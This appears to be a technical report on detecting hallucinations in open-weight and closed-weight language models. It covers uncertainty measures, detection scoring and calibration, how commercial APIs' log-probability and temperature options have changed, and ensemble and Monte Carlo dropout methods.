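# Detecting hallucinations in open-weight and closed-weight language models: the signals each kind of access allows

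## Hallucinations and the levels of access to a model

In research on language models, a hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Language models write by predicting one small piece of text after another, without checking the result against the world, so their errors read as fluently as facts. Hallucination detection is the attempt to distinguish those errors from facts. A detector can use a model's parameters (its weights), its internal activity as it writes, the probabilities it assigns to words, its answers when the question is repeated, or documents relevant to the claim.

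The signals a detector can use depend on its access to the model. Anyone can download open-weight models, such as those in the Llama and Mistral families, and run or alter them. Closed-weight models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, run on their providers' computers. Outsiders use them through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns an answer, plus whatever else the provider chooses to include.

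### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two kinds, and many recent papers follow it. A factual error contradicts facts about the world. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when the central bank's latest figure is 5.00%. A faithfulness error departs from the prompt or from the documents supplied with it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the agency approved it in 2019.

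A statement can be unfaithful to its source without being factually wrong. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *FaithBench* that if a passage states that water has a smell, the summary "water is odorless" is true but still a hallucination. Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium* that content can also be fully supported by its context and still be wrong about the world, as when a summary repeats an outdated interest rate from an old report.

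Older papers use the word "hallucination" differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness and keeps factuality separate. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) presents the newer pair of terms alongside another pair that is still in use. In that other pair, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, while an extrinsic one adds something the input does not support. Detection scores from 2022 and 2026 may therefore measure different errors under the same name.

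Faithfulness errors and factual errors call for different signals. A detector can find a faithfulness error by comparing the output with the prompt, without access to the model's internals. For a factual error, there is often no reference text in the prompt, so the detector has to fetch outside evidence or infer an error from signs of the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty is an indirect sign, since a model that has firmly learned a wrong fact will produce it with high probability every time. Pesaranghader and Li warn that uncertainty measures fail completely on such high-confidence hallucinations.

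*A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, 2026) covers 50 detection studies and counts 37 methods aimed at factual errors, 12 at faithfulness errors and one at both. The review excluded summarization, translation and answers written from retrieved documents, where most checking against a source is done, so the count does not represent the whole field well.

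Factual guessing remains common in the strongest models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false, because the calculation excludes correct answers.

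### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The signals a detector can use arise at successive stages of a transformer's computation. Suppose a model has to finish the sentence in the prompt "The Bank of Canada is expected to".

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, and attention weights determine how much comes from each one. Another step then transforms each vector separately. The vector a layer produces for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer. By the last layer, the hidden state of the prompt's last token must contain enough information to predict the next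 word. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on hidden states to test whether those states also contain usable information about truth.

The model next converts the final hidden state into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_V/T}}$$

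Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when above 1 and sharpens them when below 1. If "raise", "cut" and "hold" have logits of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2, and every other token has a negligible probability, then at a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the values that Pesaranghader and Li use for the same sentence. At a temperature of 1.5, the probability of "raise" drops to 0.52.

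The token entropy, which measures how spread out these probabilities are, is 0.90 at a temperature of 1. It would be 0 if one word had all the probability and 1.10 if the three words were equally likely.

A sampling step now draws one token at random according to the probabilities. If it draws "raise", the program appends that word to the text and runs the whole process again for the next token, and so on until the answer is complete. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of detection methods, write the probability of an entire answer $\mathbf{A}$ to a prompt $\mathbf{Q}$ as a product over its tokens:

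$$P(\mathbf{A}\mid\mathbf{Q}) = \prod_{j=k+1}^{k+a} P(q_j \mid q_{<j})$$

The prompt has $k$ tokens, the answer has $a$ tokens, and $q_{<j}$ denotes all tokens before token $j$. If "raise", "interest" and "rates" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.95 and 0.99, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.56. Software normally works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here, −0.51, −0.05 and −0.01 add up to −0.57.

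This number is the probability of a specific string of words, so it falls when the model divides probability between "raise" and "increase", even though they mean the same thing. A probability of 0.6 for "raise" describes the model's output, not the chance that the Bank of Canada will do so. How well such probabilities match the truth has to be measured.

The user receives only the words "raise interest rates". Nothing in them shows that "cut" had three chances in ten.

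### What each level of access exposes

This report distinguishes three levels of access to the generator, the model that wrote the text. With text-only access, a detector has only prompts and answers. Probability access adds the log-probabilities of some output tokens. Weight access makes it possible to read and alter everything on the path described above.

| Quantity | Text-only access | Probability access | Weight access |
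|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and finished answer | yes | yes | yes |
| More answers to the same prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer | no | yes | yes |
| Log-probabilities of rival tokens | no | usually the few likeliest | all |
| Logits and exact token entropy | no | rarely | yes |
| Hidden states and attention weights | no | no | yes |
| Altering the model's parameters | no | no | yes |

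Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model has access to its weights, the last column of the table. With a closed-weight model, outsiders have one of the other two levels of access, depending on whether the provider returns log-probabilities. These limits don't apply to the provider, which has access to its own model's weights. Even text-only access, as defined in the table, assumes that the detector can ask the model the question again, which someone who has only a finished document cannot do.

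Researchers classify these levels of access differently. Li and colleagues use three labels that match the columns: black-box for text, gray-box for probabilities, and white-box for hidden states and attention maps. Belikova and Rykov use only two, and classify token probabilities and entropy as white-box. Bestetti and colleagues do the same, and count 16 white-box methods and 34 black-box ones. They attribute the imbalance to the most capable models being available mainly through APIs.

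Semantic entropy measures how spread out a model's repeated answers are across groups of answers that mean the same thing. Researchers label the method differently. Li and colleagues call it gray-box because their version uses the likelihood of each answer, while Belikova and Rykov call it white-box. Yet Pesaranghader and Li need only the text of the answers, because they compute semantic entropy from the share that falls into each group. If four of five answers agree and one contradicts them, the semantic entropy is 0.50. A finding that "white-box" detectors do better than "black-box" ones could therefore rest partly on a method that works on any chatbot. It is safer to classify a method by the information it uses than by the label it was given.

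### A proposed division of methods

Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, state most directly what open and closed weights allow. They hold that a model's transparency determines how deep and accurate detection can be. The table below shows their comparison in slightly simplified wording.

| Kind of detection | Open-weight models | Closed-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Monte Carlo dropout, ensemble variance, Bayesian output layers | only token entropy or variance across samples |
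| Monitoring of internal states | hidden states, attention maps and logits | only the final text |
| Checking against documents | can connect to retrieval and to internal representations | can compare the output with retrieved documents |
| Consistency of repeated answers | many runs at low cost | feasible, but slow and costly through an API |
| Consistency of reasoning and answer | close inspection of the reasoning steps | only if the model prints its reasoning |
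| Custom detectors | classifiers on internal representations | analysis of the output after the fact |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on while the model answers, runs the model several times and measures how much the predictions vary. Ensemble variance is the disagreement among several models that differ in their starting point, training data or architecture. Both methods are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned rather than from ambiguity in the question. Bayesian layers serve the same purpose, using parameters that are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers.

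The table is best read as a set of claims about what is possible, since it contains no measurements. Several of these claims need qualifying before anyone tests them.

The table's entry on token entropy is the weakest. The first row lists token entropy as available for closed models, but the second lists the final text as the only output outsiders get, and token entropy can't be read from that text. Earlier in the paper, Pesaranghader and Li write that when an API withholds the full distribution, token entropy "must be estimated by sampling multiple generations" and counting which token comes next. Splitting the closed column into probability access and text-only access resolves the contradiction. A detector with probability access can compute an approximate entropy from the few most likely tokens, while one with text-only access has to sample.

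Sampling is a poor substitute for the real distribution. In the Bank of Canada example, "hold" has a probability of 0.1, so ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), and the entropy estimate will then tend to be too low. Sampling also gets harder further into an answer, because the samples diverge after the first token. To estimate the entropy at the tenth token, the detector has to feed the model the same first nine tokens repeatedly, which requires an interface that can continue a text from a fixed point.

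Other rows concern cost more than access. Repeated answers provide the same kind of text whether they come from a downloaded model or an API, and running a large open-weight model many times is cheap only for someone who already has the hardware. The row on custom detectors is too strict if it covers every way of studying a closed model's output. Below the table, Pesaranghader and Li suggest feeding that output to a smaller open-weight model and computing that model's entropy or surprisal on the text. They caution elsewhere that this measures the smaller model's uncertainty, not the generator's.

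Li and colleagues compared levels of access and found that richer access raised the best attainable detection performance but did not guarantee a gain. The table gives a reason to expect deeper access to make detection more accurate, since weight access includes everything the other levels have, but an available signal can still be useless for detection.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each answer a score, which is higher when a hallucination is more likely. The usual measure of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

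Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four correct answers the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answer with 0.9 scores higher than all four correct answers, and the other two each score higher than every correct answer except the one with 0.7. The hallucinated answer therefore has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives the detector an AUROC of about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

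Li and colleagues use AUROC as their main metric and exclude cases where the model declined to answer. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each answer by comparing it with reference answers. If GPT-4o-mini mislabels an answer, a detector that judged the answer correctly can receive a lower score.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.83. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales, but it doesn't establish what a score of 0.6 means or how high a score should be before an answer goes to a human.

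Calibration concerns the meaning of the scores. A model or detector is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

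$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say 40 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.92 but an accuracy of 0.75, and the other 60 have 0.65 and 0.60. The gaps are 0.17 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.17 + 0.6 × 0.05, or about 0.10. (Pesaranghader and Li use the same gap of 0.17 in their illustration and add all of it to the total, which their own formula does not allow unless every answer falls in that bin.)

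Good calibration and good ranking are separate properties. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers. With a sample of answers already marked right or wrong, ECE can show that a model is overconfident overall, but not which confident answer is false. It therefore doesn't cover the blind spot left by high-confidence hallucinations, although Pesaranghader and Li claim that it does.

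Confidence scores can be calibrated after a model produces them, but the choice of method depends on access. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, chosen to fit a set of labeled answers. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model is right 75% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.95, and a temperature of 1.5 lowers that probability to 0.78. The exact calculation needs the logits or the full distribution, so the few log-probabilities in a typical API response are not enough. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence score with the accuracy observed near that score, for instance 0.9 with 0.85, and the replacement values never decrease as the original scores increase. It works on any score, including one that a closed model states in words.

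The choice of cutoff depends on how common hallucinations are, which neither AUROC nor the detector's design determines. In the example with seven answers, a cutoff of 0.5 catches two of the three hallucinations and wrongly flags one of the four correct answers, so two of the three flagged answers are hallucinations. If there were forty correct answers instead of four, with the same mix of scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the same cutoff would wrongly flag ten correct answers while still catching two hallucinations, so only one in six flagged answers would be a hallucination.

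Current models differ by this much. Leaving aside partial answers, Gemini 4 Argon gave about 48 right and 2 wrong answers per hundred questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 65 right and 17 wrong, as calculated from the accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis published in October 2026. About 4% of the answers Argon gave were therefore hallucinations, compared with about 21% for Opus. If a detector caught two thirds of hallucinations and wrongly flagged a quarter of correct answers, about one in ten of its flags on Argon's answers would be correct, and about four in ten on Opus's.

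If a detector's score is a well-calibrated probability of hallucination, the cutoff follows from how harmful a missed hallucination is compared with a needless check. If a missed hallucination is nine times as harmful, the detector should flag every answer whose probability of being false is above 10%. The calibration holds only under conditions similar to those in which it was done. A new model or a harder set of questions changes the share of hallucinations, so users then have to label new answers and recalibrate the scores. Belikova and Rykov ask researchers to report the calibration procedure along with a detector's score because the choice of cutoff is part of what a benchmark measures.

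## What commercial APIs return

Since 2025, outsiders have lost much of their access to closed-weight models' log-probabilities. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically return the answer and, at most, a summary of the reasoning. Some older models still return log-probabilities.

| Model | Date | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | yes, for up to 20 candidates per token | adjustable |
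| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | fixed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning off | November 2025 to March 2026 | yes, with faults | adjustable |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no | fixed |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2025 | yes, for up to 20 candidates per token | adjustable |
| Google Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | no | setting ignored |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | no | fixed |

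### Log-probabilities from OpenAI

A full log-probability response gives the log-probability of every token in the answer. It also lists the most likely candidates for each position, with their log-probabilities. OpenAI returns up to 20 candidates per position on models of the GPT-4.1 generation. Customers have to request these values explicitly in the Responses API, the newer of its two main interfaces, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*.

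If the model chooses a token outside the 20 most likely, OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, reports a placeholder of −9999 instead of the token's actual log-probability. A detector that averages log-probabilities over an answer has to handle these placeholders separately, and it has no real values for the least likely tokens.

The larger loss came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes using log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to estimate confidence in answers written from retrieved documents, then having to remove the feature when switching to GPT-5 mini. Another user replied that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since the first one, o1-preview. The API rejects requests for them with the message "logprobs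 are not supported with reasoning models."

Reasoning does not fully explain the restriction. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reported that gpt-5-chat-latest, a GPT-5 variant that answers without reasoning, accepted a custom temperature but not a request for log-probabilities.

Access to log-probabilities partly returned with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the model to November 13, 2025, and says that its new default reasoning effort, "none", makes it answer directly. OpenAI did not announce log-probabilities as a feature of the release, but users found that they worked. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI let customers request log-probabilities or change the temperature only with reasoning effort set to "none". At any other setting, these requests produced an error, so customers could not get both reasoning and log-probabilities in one answer.

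In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread active in March 2026, one user reported server errors on GPT-5.2 requests that had worked a few days earlier. Another user could not reproduce that exact failure but tested four models, all of which returned the log-probability of the chosen token. Requests for two or more candidates per position failed with a server error on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.1 worked with up to five. A later test in the same thread got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These are users' reports, and the errors look more like bugs than policy, since OpenAI has a separate message for requests it forbids.

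The parts of the response an API returns determine which scores a detector can compute. In the Bank of Canada example, a detector that gets only the chosen token receives the probability of "raise", 0.6. It can still compute the probability of the whole answer, but it cannot estimate the token entropy because it does not receive the probability of "cut", 0.3.

Log-probabilities were sometimes missing without an error. All four models accepted a request that set the number of candidates but did not explicitly ask for log-probabilities, and they returned none. In January 2026, another user reported empty values from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. A program that replaces a missing log-probability with zero will treat the token as certain, because a log-probability of zero means a probability of 1. A detector should check that the values exist before it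 computes a score.

OpenAI tells customers moving to GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, that the model does not return log-probabilities, has no "none" setting, and does not accept a custom temperature. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, dated November 17, does not mention log-probabilities. The general API reference still describes the option, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for a parameter can depend on the model, so the reference does not establish whether these models support it.

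### Google, Anthropic and others

Google has provided log-probabilities even less consistently. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of an early version hit a daily limit after three requests. Others found that the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models they tried did not accept requests for log-probabilities. Google then officially introduced the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, on July 16, 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) showed how to get between 1 and 20 candidates per token from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

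In Dong's first example, the model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." as "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of about 0.98. "Positive" and "Negative" have log-probabilities of −4.82 and −5.63, or about 0.008 and 0.004. Dong suggests sending a case to a human when the top two values are close. Dong also suggests averaging the log-probabilities of an answer to judge how well retrieved documents support it, which is a form of hallucination detection.

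The feature is no longer available in the Gemini 3 generation. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews reported that it worked until one day the API began to reject their requests. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision, and a reply said that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Google's documentation is consistent with that reply. An older version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* has a section on the log-probabilities of output tokens, and the newer version does not.

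Gemini 2.5 is the remaining exception, though reports conflict. J_Kvt found that log-probabilities still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a user in the other thread reported that they had stopped working there too. On September 18, 2026, Google limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them (Google, 2026), so new customers have no documented way to get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 or 3. The forum reply does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which followed on October 13.

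Anthropic's API returns no log-probabilities. Customers can call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability setting as "ignored". A program moved from GPT-4.1 to Claude would keep running, but a hallucination detector that relies on log-probabilities would receive none.

xAI has offered log-probabilities in the same format as OpenAI. DeepSeek's API in 2025 returned them for its ordinary chat model but rejected requests for them on its reasoning model, much as OpenAI did. For DeepSeek and Mistral, the limits of the API matter less, because both companies publish the weights of many of their models. A customer with enough hardware can run those models and compute the missing values.

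*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that such outputs can leak information about a closed model's parameters, which gives providers one reason to be cautious. This risk does not fully explain providers' decisions, since Google launched the feature on Vertex AI more than a year later.

### Temperature and repeated answers

A detector without log-probabilities can still sample several answers to the same question and compare them. No provider prevents this, but recent changes give customers less control over the sampling.

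On July 21, 2026, Google deprecated the temperature setting and two settings that restrict which tokens the model can choose. The API ignores all three from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onward, and Google plans to reject requests that contain them starting with a future model generation. Anthropic caps temperature at 1, and Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any lower value. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature either.

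Answers can still vary at a fixed temperature, so repeated sampling remains possible, but the customer can't choose how much they vary. Many published methods compare one answer generated at a temperature near 0, where the model almost always picks the likeliest token, with several generated at a higher temperature. A researcher can't reproduce that design exactly on these models. The Gemini 3.6 Flash API accepts a temperature of 0 but ignores it, so the attempt would not fail visibly.

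Customers could also once get several answers from one request. Google's Gemini 3 models no longer allow this, and using the setting for it causes an error, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface allows only one answer per request. The detector must therefore resend the prompt for each answer, which costs more when the prompt contains long documents.

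As of September 29, 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, ten separate requests, each with a 10,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, would cost $0.22, not counting any reasoning tokens. If one request could return all ten answers and the customer paid for the prompt once, the total would be $0.04. Caching the prompt would reduce the cost of the ten separate requests to about $0.05, because OpenAI charged $2.50 per million tokens to store a prompt and $0.10 per million to reuse it.

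Some APIs also reject "prefilling", in which the customer writes the start of the model's answer. This restricts estimates of token entropy from samples, which require the model to continue repeatedly from a fixed point in its answer. Google now rejects prefilled answers on Gemini 3.6 Flash and later models, and Anthropic rejects them on Claude Fable 5.2. The prompt can still instruct these models to begin with particular words, but they may not comply.

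### Reasoning text and fine-tuning

Reasoning models also provide a signal in their written reasoning. If the reasoning ends with the conclusion that the Bank of Canada will cut its rate but the answer is "raise", the contradiction is a reason to check the answer. Pesaranghader and Li listed comparing reasoning and answer in this way as available for closed models only if the model prints its reasoning.

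The largest providers mostly do not show a model's reasoning in full. OpenAI can return reasoning tokens in encrypted form, which a customer's program can pass back to the model in a later request but cannot read. It also offers summaries, and added a concise version with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Google offers summaries too. Claude Fable 5 omits its reasoning by default and can return a summary instead, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. Claude Fable 5.2 always has reasoning available and adjusts how much it does, so customers can't switch it off. DeepSeek, by contrast, returned its reasoning model's full working in 2025.

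A summary is weaker evidence than the original text. It can leave out the step where the error occurred or make an uncertain passage sound certain. If a detector finds a contradiction between the summary and the answer, the summary itself may have introduced it.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, gives customers some influence over a closed model's parameters. A customer could use it to teach the model to label statements as supported or unsupported. OpenAI opened GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to fine-tuning on labeled examples in April 2025. In June 2025 it added training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for all three GPT-4.1 models. The changelog lists no newer general-purpose model for fine-tuning after that. OpenAI's page for GPT-5 listed fine-tuning as supported, but a user in *☠ GPT-5 update Documentation Errors* reported that it was not.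 The provider trains the model on its own computers, and the customer never receives the parameters or the hidden states.

### Who holds which access

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company and see only what the host's API returns. Anyscale's *Output log probabilities* describes one such service, which returned log probabilities for at most five candidates per token for models such as Mixtral and did not support them for two versions of Llama 2. Anyone who downloaded those Llama models could compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

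Server software also limits what is returned. Text Generation Inference, a Hugging Face program for running open-weight models, returns the log-probabilities of output tokens only on request, according to a user's summary in *Add scores output from TGI*. For the log-probabilities of prompt tokens, the operator must also turn on a setting when starting the server. This setting matters for methods that feed existing text to a model and measure the probability the model assigns to it. The software does not normally return the full set of logits.

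A developer's API may offer less than the model's published weights do. Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K2.5, so anyone running the model can choose any temperature. According to Moonshot AI's *models overview*, the hosted version has a fixed temperature and returns only one answer per request. The earlier Kimi K2 models could return up to five.

Providers of closed models have full access to their own models' weights. OpenAI can compute exact token entropies for GPT-6 Astra and train probes on its hidden states, but it gives customers neither the entropies nor the hidden states. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced automatic checks for misaligned behavior during agent work, which can raise an alert or stop a conversation. It is unclear from the changelog whether these checks use text or internal activity, and they do not give customers a hallucination score.

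Outside auditors can negotiate access that customers do not have. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the model's reasoning traces rather than just summaries of them. This is still much less access than having the model's weights.

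## Monte Carlo dropout and ensemble variance

Anyone who has downloaded a model can alter its weights slightly, repeat a question and see whether the answer changes. Customers of a closed-weight model can't do this, except through the limited fine-tuning that some providers sell. Variation in the answers is useful because the same probability can have two very different causes.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.55 that a statement about a company's profit is true. The statement may be ambiguous, for instance because it leaves out the year, and then more training would not settle it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the training data may have contained so little about the company that another training run could have ended at 0.9 or 0.2, which is called epistemic uncertainty. The output is 0.55 in both cases, so to tell them apart, a detector has to compare several sets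 of weights that fit the training data about equally well.

A high probability does not rule out epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, point out that softmax can turn an arbitrary extrapolation into a probability near 1, even for an input unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Splitting the entropy

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question, and each model in the group is a member. Let $p_m$ be the probability distribution that member $m$ gives for the answer, with $M$ members in all. The entropy $H$ of the averaged distribution is the total uncertainty, and it splits into two parts:

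$$H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + I$$

The average entropy of the members' distributions estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It measures how much the members disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is zero if all members give the same distribution.

In this example, two four-member ensembles judge whether a statement is true. Entropies are in nats (natural logarithms).

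| Ensemble | Probability of "true" from each member | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.484 | 0.204 |
| Agreeing | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |

The divided members have entropies of 0.325, 0.500, 0.611 and 0.500, which average 0.484. Each member assigns fairly high probability to its answer, but their answers differ. A detector given only the average probability of 0.55 could not distinguish the two ensembles.

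Mutual information can detect some high-confidence hallucinations. If one ensemble member gives a false statement a probability of 0.95 and the others give it much less, the disagreement exposes the error. But if all four members give it 0.99, the total entropy is 0.06 and the mutual information is zero. Members trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes common in that data, so their agreement is weak evidence that a statement isn't a widespread misconception.

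### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout makes several sets of weights from one network, which takes less compute than training several networks. During training, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, such as 0.1, choosing units afresh for every example. Gal and Ghahramani keep dropout on at prediction time. They run the same input through the network $T$ times, and the units left on in each pass act as one member of an ensemble. The average of the $T$ outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the measure of uncertainty.

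For a network that predicts a single number, with outputs $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_T$ and average $\bar{y}$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2} - \bar{y}^2$$

The constant $1/\tau$ represents noise in the data. For a language model, each pass gives a distribution over the next token instead, and the detector can put the $T$ distributions into the entropy formula above.

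Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout brings the distribution created by the random selections closer to the posterior of a related statistical model, a deep Gaussian process. The posterior is the distribution over possible weights that remains plausible given the training data, so the spread of the outputs can be read as an estimate of uncertainty as well as a measure of the network's sensitivity to dropped units. They also trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested predictions far outside the measured period. The predictions were implausible with or without Monte Carlo dropout, but with it they came with a large uncertainty.

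### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks, each starting from different random weights and going through the full training data in a different order. They then averaged the networks' predicted probabilities. They recommend using five networks, and found that giving each one a different random sample of the data made results worse, since a network trained on such a sample sees only about 63% of the distinct examples.

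Ensembles of separately trained networks were better than dropout at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, for which every answer is wrong. Adding ensemble members raised the predictive entropy on letters much faster than adding dropout passes, and Monte Carlo dropout left some letters with an entropy near zero. This is probably because networks with different starting points can reach different solutions, while dropout passes are all variations on one solution.

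An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, and five times the storage and inference compute of a single network. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach nonviable for current language models because of the time and cost of training.

### From one prediction to a whole answer

A digit classifier chooses one of ten digits, but a language model generates a sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, too many to compute the entropy over all of them. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, showed how to approximate this entropy for translation and speech recognition.

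Their simplest estimate of disagreement goes through an answer token by token. Every member reads the same text up to token $l$ and gives its distribution for that token. The detector computes the mutual information $I_l$ of those distributions and averages it over the $L$ tokens of the answer:

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} I_l$$

This approximation produces a score for each token as well as for the answer, but it stays inexact however many answers the detector samples. Malinin and Gales therefore also proposed reverse mutual information, which measures how far each ensemble member is from the average. The detector can estimate it without that bias by sampling answers from the combined ensemble.

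*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for estimating uncertainty in language models, adds up the token values without dividing by the length. A 200-token answer therefore gets ten times the score of a 20-token answer with the same disagreement per token.

An ensemble can also combine its members' probabilities in two ways. Suppose one member gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1. Averaging at each token gives the whole answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying within each member and then averaging gives (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. The second method follows the theory more closely, because the theory assumes that one set of weights produces the entire answer. But in the experiments, averaging at each token gave slightly better translations and more robust uncertainty scores.

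Differences in wording remain a problem with either version, since mutual information goes up when one member favors "raise" and another "increase".

Malinin and Gales tested ensembles of ten translation models and found that the best uncertainty measure depended on the task. Total uncertainty was better than disagreement among the models for finding poor translations. On a scale where 0% is a random ranking of translations by quality and 100% is a perfect one, total uncertainty scored 45.8% for English to German, and the best measure of disagreement scored 28.9%.

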